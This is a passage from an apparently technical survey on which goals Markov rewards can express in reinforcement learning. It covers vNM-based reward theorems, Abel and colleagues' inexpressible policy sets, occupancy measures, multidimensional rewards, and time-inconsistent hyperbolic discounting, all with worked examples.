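γ(b)(u(a) − u(b)) > 0,

so u(b) − u(a) would have to be negative. No discount function avoids the contradiction, since discounts cannot be negative and a discount of 0 would make the agent indifferent. There is nothing incoherent about the agent. It can satisfy all four vNM axioms, for example with a utility equal to the number of times it switches. Its only fault, if it is one, is that the value of a depends on what came before. Bowling and colleagues find the same conflict in one of Abel and colleagues' two kinds of counterexample.

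The owner who wants the garden watered also fails. Going home straight after entering the garden changed the history's utility by −2, while going home after watering changed it by 6. By the formula, these changes are γ(enter)r(home) and γ(enter)γ(water)r(home). The discount for watering, γ(water), would therefore have to be their ratio, −3, but a discount cannot be negative.

In both cases, a small record of the past would be enough: either the last choice or whether the garden has been watered. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) constructs the smallest such record for a broad class of preferences by merging histories that the agent regards as equivalent no matter what happens next.

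Other agents satisfy temporal γ-indifference but fail one of the vNM axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that if only continuity fails, the reward becomes a list of numbers in strict order of priority. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. However, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves that, in tasks of fixed length, an optimal policy can exist even when no reward expresses the goal, including rewards that depend on the whole history. One example is a goal that treats any chance of a particular event as unacceptable.

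### Stronger and weaker conditions

Given the vNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness are equivalent if γ(t) can be any positive number, including those above 1. Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for all γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof assumes γ(t) > 0, and the equivalence fails at 0. A transition with γ(t) = 0 makes the agent indifferent between everything that could follow it, whereas memorylessness requires any preference between continuations to remain when the same transition precedes both. Tasks that end rely on transitions with γ(t) = 0, so temporal γ-indifference covers a common case that memorylessness excludes.

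Neither condition gives the plain sum of rewards, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two lotteries each contain a branch of probability p, and both branches begin with the same trajectory. Under additivity, replacing this shared beginning with another that ends in the same state never changes which lottery the agent prefers, even if the lotteries' other branches differ. Memorylessness guarantees this only when the other branches are the same.

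For example, suppose a traveller prefers a heavy lunch to a light one and a good concert to a mediocre one, but a heavy lunch makes her so drowsy that whatever follows counts for a tenth as much. The heavy lunch has a reward of 2 and the light lunch 1, while the good concert has a reward of 10 and the mediocre concert 9. The heavy lunch and the good concert are then worth 2 + 1 = 3, and the light lunch and the mediocre concert are worth 1 + 9 = 10. She prefers the good concert after either lunch, so her preferences are memoryless, and a Markov reward with variable discounts represents them. But they are not additive, because then the better lunch followed by the better concert could not be worse than the light lunch followed by the mediocre concert, and she could choose each separately.

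An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, describes agents that care only about where they start and end. The utility of a trajectory is then the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this description but gymnastics does not, since gymnasts are trying to do the routine well, not just finish it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom of Bowling and colleagues by requiring the same discount for every transition.

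| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Multiplier on what follows a transition |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number, set by the transition |
| Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, set by the transition |
| Fixed discount indifference | One number for all transitions, above 0 and at most 1 |
| Additivity | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | 1, with the change in potential as the reward |

### Total, discounted, average and episodic reward

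In the Markov Reward Theorem, the agent's preferences determine γ(t), and therefore the form of cumulative reward. Textbooks usually present this form as the designer's choice.

If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, the objective is the ordinary discounted sum. If γ(t) is 0 for some transition, such as the final move of a game, later rewards don't count and the task is episodic. A standard episodic task with discounting therefore uses two values of γ, a constant before the final transition and 0 at that transition.

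If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises total reward. This total may be infinite over an endless future, so Bowling and colleagues compare policies by which one has the higher total after n steps, from some n onwards. Under R₁ without discounting, Stay has earned n after n steps and Settle has earned 3(n − 1). Stay leads after one step, but Settle leads from the second step on, so it is the better policy.

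This comparison always favours the policy with the higher average reward per step, provided the averages exist, because a lead that grows in proportion to n eventually exceeds any early deficit. It can also rank policies with equal averages. A robot that waits at the dock for one step before settling in the garden has the same long-run average, 3 per step, as one that leaves at once. But after n steps it has earned 3n − 5, while the other has earned 3n − 3, so it stays 2 behind for ever.

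### The agent's goals and the designer's

So far the histories have consisted of the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of subjective goals, and in it the agent can compute the reward from what it has just seen and done. Often the goal belongs to someone else, which they call the case of objective goals. For example, the robot may observe only its own location, while its owner watches the plants from a window. The axioms then apply to the owner's preferences over histories of the owner's observations, and the reward is Markov with respect to those observations. The robot has to receive the reward as a separate signal, because it can't work out from its location how the plants are doing.

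Bowling and colleagues have the owner multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, instead of sending the reward and the discount separately. The agent then only has to add up the rewards, but the owner must keep a running product of the discounts. More generally, the owner's observations may contain a record of the past that the agent's lack. Rewards can then express some goals that would violate the axiom if they were defined over the agent's observations alone.

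When the axioms hold, a procedure can construct the reward and the discount from comparisons alone. It collects every single transition, every transition repeated twice, and the empty history, and sorts them from worst to best. For each one it then searches for the mixture of the best and the worst that is equally good, which gives its utility on a common scale. Setting the empty history to 0, the reward r(t) is the utility of t. Repeating the transition gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so

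γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

For the robot under R₁, staying in the garden for one step has utility 3 and staying for two steps has utility 4.5, so the discount is 4.5/3 − 1 = ½. With n transitions, the number of operations grows roughly as n log n, regardless of how long the agent runs.

The formula fails when the reward is 0, as it is for going through the gate under R₁, because it then divides 0 by 0. In that case, we can put t in front of another history h with non-zero utility and use (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h) instead. If t is going through the gate and h is staying in the garden for a step, then u(t·h) is 1.5, u(t) is 0 and u(h) is 3, so the result is (1.5 − 0)/3 = ½ again.

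The procedure may require preferences about histories that the agent will never encounter. For example, the robot could repeat its attempt to leave the dock only if it found the gate locked. This happens because goals are defined without reference to an environment. Pitis objects to a similar requirement in earlier work in economics, arguing that a chess player need not have any opinion about a game in which the same pawn makes its opening move three times in a row. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid most of the problem by considering only trajectories possible in a given environment, but their reward is then not guaranteed to work in a different one.

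### Comparing policies that never stop

The theorem is about lotteries over finite histories, but policies may run for ever. Bowling and colleagues therefore assume that one policy is at least as good as another if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, the agent regards the first policy's n-step histories as at least as good as the second's. Abel and Ho call this one choice among several, and note that it allows the preference to switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

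Sometimes the comparison between two policies never settles. Suppose there is no discounting, and the robot earns 2 for going out to the garden, 0 for coming back and 1 for each step it stays at the dock. If it shuttles from the start, its running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and so on. If it waits one step at the dock first, they are 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 and so on. The policy with the higher total changes at every step, so neither is at least as good as the other. The agent's ranking of policies is therefore incomplete, even though its preferences over finite histories are complete.

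With discounting, the rule can also strictly rank options that the usual objective treats as equal. If the reward for staying at the dock is 1.5, Stay and Settle both have a value of 3 over an infinite horizon. After n steps, however, Stay has earned 3 − 3/2ⁿ and Settle 3 − 6/2ⁿ, so Stay is always ahead and the rule ranks it higher. Potential shaping can reverse this ranking. Giving the garden a potential of 4 and the dock 0 adds 4/2ⁿ to Settle's running total, which puts Settle ahead at every step, although both values remain 3.

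Horizon continuity, Pitis's alternative, would treat the two policies as equally good in both versions, because it values an endless plan by the limit of its values over finite horizons. But it excludes totals that grow without bound, and average reward with them. For discounted tasks the two approaches differ only over ties, so the choice matters mainly to someone who wants the complete policy ordering. Without discounting, the choice determines whether some goals are allowed at all.

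### Judging histories that stop halfway

A further assumption is that people or agents have preferences about finite histories themselves. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people who compare unfinished trajectories also consider what will happen next. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One trajectory takes a single step to the left edge of a grid, for a total reward of −1. The other has a total reward of −2 but makes more progress. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end, she will prefer the second trajectory. With the same goal, she will prefer the first if she thinks the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure.

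This is a problem when applying the procedure above to human judgements, because the procedure treats the utility of a single transition as its reward. A chess player asked about a history that consists only of capturing the queen will probably rate it highly. The procedure will then assign a reward to the capture itself, even if all she wants is to win.

Marklund and Van Roy address this by modelling each judgement as the reward so far plus an estimate V of the reward still to come, which accounts for the person's beliefs. They infer both the reward and V from her choices. They prove that the inferred reward expresses her real preferences over endless trajectories even if her beliefs are false, provided that she imagines the same kind of future after every trajectory and that the starting point has no lasting effect on that future. The proof assumes that some reward represents those preferences,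 so it gives no independent support to the axioms.

### Whether what might have happened matters

Pitis's deeper objection is to treating histories as the objects of preference. A history records how each uncertainty turned out. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, meets no one and arrives a minute early. The outcome was good but the decision was terrible, and it is unclear which we should judge the trip by. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories should satisfy independence without further assumptions, since people often consider what else could have happened. If the lucky trip is worth less because it might have ended in a crash, its worth depends on the lottery it came from. Mixing it with other outcomes can then change how it compares with a slower trip, which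 independence forbids.

Part of this objection is easy to answer. The driver's utility over histories can discourage overtaking without penalising the lucky trip, because the histories that end in a crash already lower the policy's expected utility. A Markov reward can also penalise the manoeuvre itself, because a transition includes the action. A difficulty remains because the danger depended on how likely an oncoming car was, and this fact about the environment appears in neither the observations nor the actions. One could add it to the designer's observations, just as counting counterfactual results as part of the outcome accommodated the doctor's preferences, but the designer would then have to know the probabilities.

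Bowling and colleagues defend independence indirectly, through a consequence of it that they call sequential consistency. This requires that if you prefer one continuation to another after some possible history, you still prefer it once that history has happened. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence itself. It is attractive, but someone who cares about what might have been is likely to reject it too, because it implies that alternative pasts should make no difference to what she does now. Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people violate the vNM axioms by distinguishing the goals people have from how they behave in pursuing them.

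Prospects avoid the difficulty because a starting state and a policy leave every uncertainty unresolved. But an agent in a given state only chooses among prospects that begin there, so to compare prospects from different states, Pitis imagines a designer choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which state the agent will be in. He also has to assume that earlier history does not affect preferences over prospects, or else build that history into the state. He admits there is no obvious way to elicit such preferences in practice. People can at least look at and compare histories, which may be reason enough to start from histories when the aim is to learn a reward from human choices.

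## Sets and rankings of policies that no Markov reward produces

Designers often state a task by describing how the agent should behave, without ranking histories. Abel and colleagues ask whether a designer, Alice, can always find a Markov reward that conveys such a task to a learning agent, Bob. They assume that Alice knows the environment exactly, including its discount rate.

### Three forms of task

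The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies, which may be any non-empty set. A reward can realise it strictly (the acceptable policies tie for best, above all the others) or loosely (they only have to beat the others).
- A partial order on policies, which is a list of comparisons saying that one policy is better than another or just as good. A reward realises it if the policies' values from the starting state agree with every comparison. Pairs missing from the list may fall either way.
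- A partial order on trajectories of some fixed length, which a reward realises if their discounted returns agree with every comparison. Alice might prefer trajectories that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or a subgoal within twenty, to all others.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of these forms, there is an environment and a task for which no Markov reward realises the task in that environment. Abel and Ho later summarise this theorem as the stronger claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is false if the environment has only one state, because each policy then repeats a single action for ever, and Alice can rank the actions as she likes by rewarding them differently. The stronger claim holds when there are at least two states and two actions, for a reason given below.

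### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

One kind of counterexample has two states, and the agent never reaches the second if it takes action a₂ in the first. Alice accepts only the policy that takes a₂ in the first state and a₁ in the second. The policy that takes a₂ in both states produces the same behaviour, so no reward can give it a lower value. Abel, Dabney and colleagues call this the steady-state case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*.

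The two versions of Stay, Return and Remain, are another example. If the robot found itself in the garden, it would go home under Return and stay in the garden under Remain.

Bowling and colleagues reject such a task because they derive preferences between policies from preferences between histories, and Return and Remain produce the same histories. They also object more generally to defining goals as behaviour, because if the goal already specifies the right policy, the agent only has to work out how to execute it.

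Alice might still have a good reason to prefer Return, such as a worry that someone will carry the robot into the garden. In that case she has left something out of the environment. If the robot starts in the garden half the time, a reward of 1 for staying at the dock and 0 for everything else makes Return worth 1.5 and Remain worth 1.

### When the right action depends on another choice

The other kind of counterexample, the entailment case, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a conveyor moves the robot between the dock and the garden at every step, whatever the robot does. The robot chooses only whether to ring a bell in each place. Alice wants it to ring the bell in exactly one place and doesn't mind which. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, with two states, two actions and two acceptable policies, each of which takes different actions in the two states.

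With γ = ½, the robot spends 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted steps at the dock and 2/3 in the garden. Let a and b be the rewards for ringing and keeping quiet at the dock, and c and d the rewards for ringing and keeping quiet in the garden.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ring at the dock only | Yes | 4a/3 + 2d/3 |
| Ring in the garden only | Yes | 4b/3 + 2c/3 |
| Ring in both | No | 4a/3 + 2c/3 |
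| Never ring | No | 4b/3 + 2d/3 |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both of the others, so no reward realises the set even loosely. The same equality holds for two-step trajectories, with weights of 1 and γ, so this example proves the theorem for all three forms of task.

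If Alice objects only to a robot that never rings, a reward of 1 for each ring realises the task loosely. The three acceptable policies have values 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and never ringing has value 0. No reward realises this task strictly, because any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal values also gives never ringing that value.

Abel and colleagues also give the example of a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

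Such cases arise whenever Alice accepts exactly two policies that differ in at least two states. Call policies neighbours if they differ in only one state. By the policy improvement theorem, any policy that is not optimal in every state has a neighbour that is at least as good. If one of Alice's two policies is not optimal in every state, she does not accept this neighbour, because her other policy differs in at least two states. If both are optimal in every state, a policy that copies one of them in a single state where they differ, and the other elsewhere, is also optimal, and Alice does not accept it either.

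This argument works for any transition probabilities and any γ below 1. Letting Alice choose the transition probabilities or γ along with the reward would therefore not help, as Abel and colleagues prove for their own example. Any environment with at least two states and two actions contains two such policies, so Abel and Ho's stronger statement is true in all such environments.

Bowling and colleagues trace the entailment case to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, the same violation as in the agent that likes variety. Ringing in the garden is better than keeping quiet if the robot kept quiet at the dock, and worse if it rang there. Bowling and colleagues' explanation mentions only one of these two preferences, which would not violate the axiom by itself. Here too, a record of the last choice would let a reward express the goal.

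### Value and the occupancy measure

Adding up values worked in the bell example because, for a given reward, a policy's value depends only on its occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times it makes each transition. Suppose the robot is back at the gate, with γ = ½ and an equal chance of starting at the dock or in the garden. Its four deterministic policies have the following counts.

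| | Stay at dock | Go to garden | Go home | Stay in garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy's value is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Under R₁, whose rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 3, the values are 1.5 for Return, 4 for Remain, 4.5 for Settle and 0 for Shuttle.

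*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that value is a linear function of the occupancy measure but not of the policy itself. For example, suppose the robot tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to leave the dock, and stays in the garden once it gets there. Its action probabilities are halfway between those of Remain and Settle, but its occupancy measure is one third of Remain's plus two thirds of Settle's. Its value under R₁ is therefore 4⅓, whereas the simple average of their values is 4¼.

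### Finding the reward, or showing that none exists

Linearity makes it possible to test whether a task is expressible. The environment determines each policy's occupancy measure, so only the rewards are unknown, and each of Alice's comparisons becomes a linear inequality in them. Abel and colleagues require the value of every strictly better policy to exceed that of the worse one by at least ε, and use a linear program to maximise ε. The rewards must stay within a fixed range, since otherwise scaling them up could increase ε without limit. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a reward that realises the task. Otherwise no such reward exists.

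In the bell example, ringing only at the dock must beat ringing in both places, so ⅔(d − c) ≥ ε. Ringing only in the garden must beat never ringing, so ⅔(c − d) ≥ ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the program reports failure.

Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one soon becomes impractical, since ten states and three actions already give 59,049 policies. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in only one state. In this example, two acceptable policies have at most 40 such neighbours. From any unacceptable policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy beats all of these neighbours, the optimal policy must be acceptable, so the path to it passes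 through one of them. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but a complete ranking of all policies is exponentially long in the number of states. The method also works only if rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice can use only rewards of 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, because it can encode a version of the logic problem 3-SAT. If she wants one reward for several environments with the same states and actions, she can combine their inequalities in a single program.

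### How often random tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how many sets of acceptable policies a Markov reward can realise. Their standard setup was an environment with four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and a set of two policies. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount rate, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 sets and tested both strict and loose realisation.

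In almost every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed. Loose realisation was often possible where strict realisation was not. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues find theesecond trend the most striking. They plot the shares without giving percentages, and warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

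The argument about neighbours explains much of the last trend, since two policies that differ in several states can never form an expressible set by themselves. The experiment is weaker evidence about practical tasks, because designers are unlikely to choose acceptable policies at random, and the sets they want could be easier or harder to express than random ones.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the program had constructed. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire never moved in a direction that risked entering it, and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal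 and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward expresses a different task, so this result doesn't make it worse. The constructed reward also had an advantage because it contained a good deal of information about the answer.

### Why half the rankings are missing

Apart from the names, the gate with a random start is the same environment as a small example that Skalse and colleagues analyse completely. There are 24 ways to rank its four deterministic policies without ties, and Markov rewards can produce 12 of them. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the ranking, so we need only consider the 12 rankings that place Settle above Return, of which Markov rewards can produce six.

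The table of counts shows which six are missing. Return's row plus Settle's row equals 1.5 times Remain's row plus half of Shuttle's, so for every reward

V(Return) + V(Settle) = 1.5 V(Remain) + 0.5 V(Shuttle).

This excludes the four rankings that place Remain and Shuttle both above, or both below, the other two policies. It also excludes two less obvious ones. If the order from worst to best were Return, Shuttle, Settle, Remain, the left side would be less than V(Shuttle) + V(Remain), but the right side would be greater than that sum because it moves half a unit of weight from Shuttle to the better policy, Remain. The order Remain, Return, Shuttle, Settle fails because it reverses both inequalities.

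The four occupancy measures are the corners of a flat four-sided figure. A reward corresponds to a direction in the plane of the figure and ranks the policies by how far they lie in that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies swaps order twice, which gives 12 rankings. In the bell example the figure is a parallelogram, so some pairs swap at the same moment, and rewards can produce only 8 of the 24 rankings.

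As rewards change continuously, two policies must tie before they can swap places, so each ranking allows only certain ties. In the order Return, Remain, Settle, Shuttle, for example, Return can tie with Remain without changing the rest of the order. Rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the table's columns, produce this tie by giving the policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5. Settle can also tie with Shuttle, but Remain cannot tie with Settle. If any three policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

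Choosing a reward gives much less control over the ranking of policies in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policies' occupancy measures lie in a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but their occupancy measures lie in a space with only 8 dimensions.

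Including random policies tightens the restriction further. Skalse and colleagues studied when reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a proxy reward and badly by the true one, is impossible. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither treats all policies as equally good. If this holds across all random policies, the two rewards must produce exactly the same ranking. If their values increased in different directions, some small change of policy would raise one and lower the other. So a designer cannot simplify a ranking of all policies by merging a few of its levels, even where this is possible for the deterministic policies alone.

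### What several reward dimensions add

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies rewards that are lists of numbers. A policy is acceptable if its value in each dimension reaches a specified minimum. Each minimum sets a flat boundary in the space of occupancy measures, and the acceptable region consists of the points on the correct side of every boundary.

A two-dimensional reward is enough for the bell example. The first dimension gives 1 for each ring and the second gives −1, and their values must be at least ½ and −3/2. The discounted number of rings must therefore lie between ½ and 3/2. Ringing in only one place gives 4/3 or 2/3, which is within the limits, while ringing in both gives 2 and never ringing gives 0. Miura uses the same construction with γ = 0.9 and limits of 2 and 8.

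The general conditions use the convex hull of a set of policies, which consists of all weighted averages of their occupancy measures:

- A single reward with a minimum value can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if their convex hulls do not meet.
- Some number of dimensions can separate them if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. One dimension per unacceptable policy is always enough, and often fewer will do.

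In the bell example, the two hulls cross because they are the diagonals of a parallelogram. But a deterministic policy's occupancy measure is always a corner of the space of occupancy measures, so it can't be an average of others. A reward with several dimensions can therefore realise any set of deterministic policies, except when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure, as in the steady-state case.

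This guarantee does not extend to random policies. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to ring has an occupancy measure exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies. If Alice accepts those two, she must also accept the random policy, however many dimensions she uses. Miura's method also only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and Miura leaves extending it to general rankings for later work.

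Miura suggests that such sets violate the independence axiom, whereas Bowling and colleagues say they violate temporal γ-indifference. Both can be right, because they treat different things as outcomes. Suppose Alice can toss a coin at the start to choose between the two acceptable policies, or toss one to choose between the two unacceptable policies. These lotteries have the same occupancy measure. If only the occupancy measure matters, Alice must be indifferent between them, even though independence requires her to prefer the first. If whole histories matter, the lotteries differ, because only the first guarantees that the bell rings in exactly one place. Alice can then satisfy independence, but her utility is not a sum of Markov rewards.

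## Agents that discount the future non-exponentially

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) cites evidence for it from humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. A hyperbolic discounter can have an ordinary Markov reward. But its weights can cause its preferences to change over time even when it learns nothing new, and then it is unclear which preferences a translation should preserve.

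### How a preference reverses

Let k be 1, so the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The agent can take a reward of 10, or wait one more step for a reward of 15.

| Steps until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |

Five steps ahead, the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the 10 becomes available, the agent measures delays from that moment and takes the 10. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because it prefers the 15 if γ is above ⅔ and the 10 if γ is below ⅔, however far away both rewards are.

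People show the same pattern. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an example: many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Such people violate dynamic consistency, one of the axioms from which Pitis derived his form of reward.

### When plans stay the same

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to change in any way as the agent ages. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward arriving at step t. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal by its weights at one step are also optimal by its weights at any other. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

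dₖ(t) = αₖd₀(t) for every t ≥ k.

The later weights must be a positive multiple of the original ones over the remaining future. This condition is clearly sufficient, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

For the other direction, suppose the ratio between two weights changes over time. At the start, the hyperbolic agent gives steps 5 and 6 the weights 1/6 and 1/7, so the later weight is 6/7 of the earlier one. At step 5 the weights are 1 and ½, so the ratio is ½. We can always find two rewards whose ratio lies between the two weight ratios, and the agent will reverse its choice between them. Rewards of 10 at step 5 and 15 at step 6 have this effect, because 10/15 = ⅔ lies between ½ and 6/7.

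If the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that satisfies the condition. Each step that passes must rescale all the weights by a common factor, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. Strotz (1955) had already proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

An agent can avoid the restriction by attaching its weights to dates instead of delays. If it always gives step t the weight 1/(1 + t), then at step 5 the weights of steps 5 and 6 are still 1/6 and 1/7, and it waits for the reward of 15 as planned. An agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones is also consistent. But an agent that always looks ten steps ahead is inconsistent, because at each step it starts counting rewards it had previously ignored.

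Slightly inconsistent discounting does limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most roughly the total amount its weights change from step to step. Rounding errors in an exponential discount therefore cannot ruin an agent's plans.

### Adding a clock

A consistent agent with non-exponential weights becomes an exponential discounter if its state includes the time. Let d(t) be the weight that it gives to step t, and choose any γ between 0 and 1. In a state s at step t, define the new reward as

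R′(s, t, a, s′) = (d(t)/γᵗ) R(s, a, s′).

Exponential discounting multiplies this reward by γᵗ, which cancels the γᵗ in the denominator and leaves d(t)R(s, a, s′). With γ = ½, the reward of 10 at step 5 becomes 53.3 and the reward of 15 at step 6 becomes 137.1. After discounting, they are worth 1.67 and 2.14, as before.

Every policy keeps its value, so the translation preserves the full ordering of policies, including which are best. It also works in every environment where the original values are finite, because the clock advances the same way whatever the transition probabilities. However, the rescaled rewards can become very large. With hyperbolic weights and γ = ½, the multiplier is nearly 50,000 by step 20.

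One can avoid this by keeping the rewards unchanged and letting the discount depend on the time step. The discount between steps t and t + 1 is then d(t + 1)/d(t), which is ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on for hyperbolic weights. The first three multiply to ¼, the correct weight for step 3. This is the form used in the Markov Reward Theorem, where the discount depends on the transition, except that the transition now includes the time.

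Some agents restart their discount weights at every step. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) adds time to the state for these agents. The agent's objective then depends on its starting state instead of its starting time, but the agent remains inconsistent.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Strotz proposed that someone who expects to change her mind should choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines this kind of agent and two others for MDPs.

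In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. A member can either go home or exercise, which gives a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later, when the agent enjoys the benefits. The discount weights are again 1, ½ and ⅓.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value of the rest after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | None |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
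| Buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy and exercise. After buying, the agent would rather go home.

- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys and exercises.
- A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best now, without expecting to change its mind. It buys and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and makes the best choice given that prediction. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying.

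With exponential discounting, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave optimally. Skalse and Abate prove that each kind of policy exists in every MDP that must end within a fixed number of steps. The naive and sophisticated agents can choose actions based only on the current state, but the resolute agent may also need to know the time.

A naive agent can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. It gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. At each step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step.

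### What a reward can reproduce

The clock reduction applies to the resolute agent's whole objective. With γ = ½, the rewards in the gym become −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 40 for the benefits. The three plans are still worth 0, −1 and 1 at the start. After the agent buys, exercising is now worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent doesn't want to leave. This example doesn't need an explicit clock, because the agent can reach each place at only one time.

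For the naive agent, a reward can reproduce only the behaviour. An indicator reward can make any policy optimal, including buying and then going home. But the agent initially ranks that plan as the worst of the three, so any reward that reproduces the behaviour misrepresents the preferences that led the agent to buy. The agent behaves this way because its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones, and a single consistent objective cannot represent that conflict.

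The sophisticated agent needs a different account because its later choices limit what it can achieve now. Lattimore and Hutter treat each time step as a separate player, who chooses one action and judges the result by that step's weights. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would want to depart from at their own step, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists, provided that rewards in the distant future eventually stop mattering.

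In the gym example, this agent goes home if the doors are unlocked, but buys a membership if the doors lock behind new members until they have exercised. Its choice depends on a temptation to leave early that it never faces in either case. Both cases allow it to go home at once or to join and exercise, so no utility function over trajectories can make both choices uniquely optimal. The agent would even pay to have the doors locked, whereas a reward maximiser never gains by losing an option.

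Lattimore and Hutter obtain a similar result within one environment. Their agent enters one of two branches at random. The branches differ only in a single reward, which the agent never collects. The agent still behaves differently in the two branches, and no fixed set of discount weights, applied to the original rewards, makes both choices optimal. An indicator reward could make both optimal in that environment, but it would not explain why the agent acts differently when the tempting rewards change.

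There may also be several equilibria. If the agent with the growing reward is sophisticated, each player wants to stop if the next one will wait, and to wait if the next one will stop. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which the players at odd steps stop and one in which the players at even steps stop. The first player prefers the second equilibrium, which gives ⅔ instead of ½, but both satisfy the definition.

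Economists meet the same difficulty in models of saving, where they often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies one extra constant discount to everything after the present. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts that sophisticated savers who discount this way save less than exponential discounters, and that the game among their successive selves can have a continuum of equilibria.

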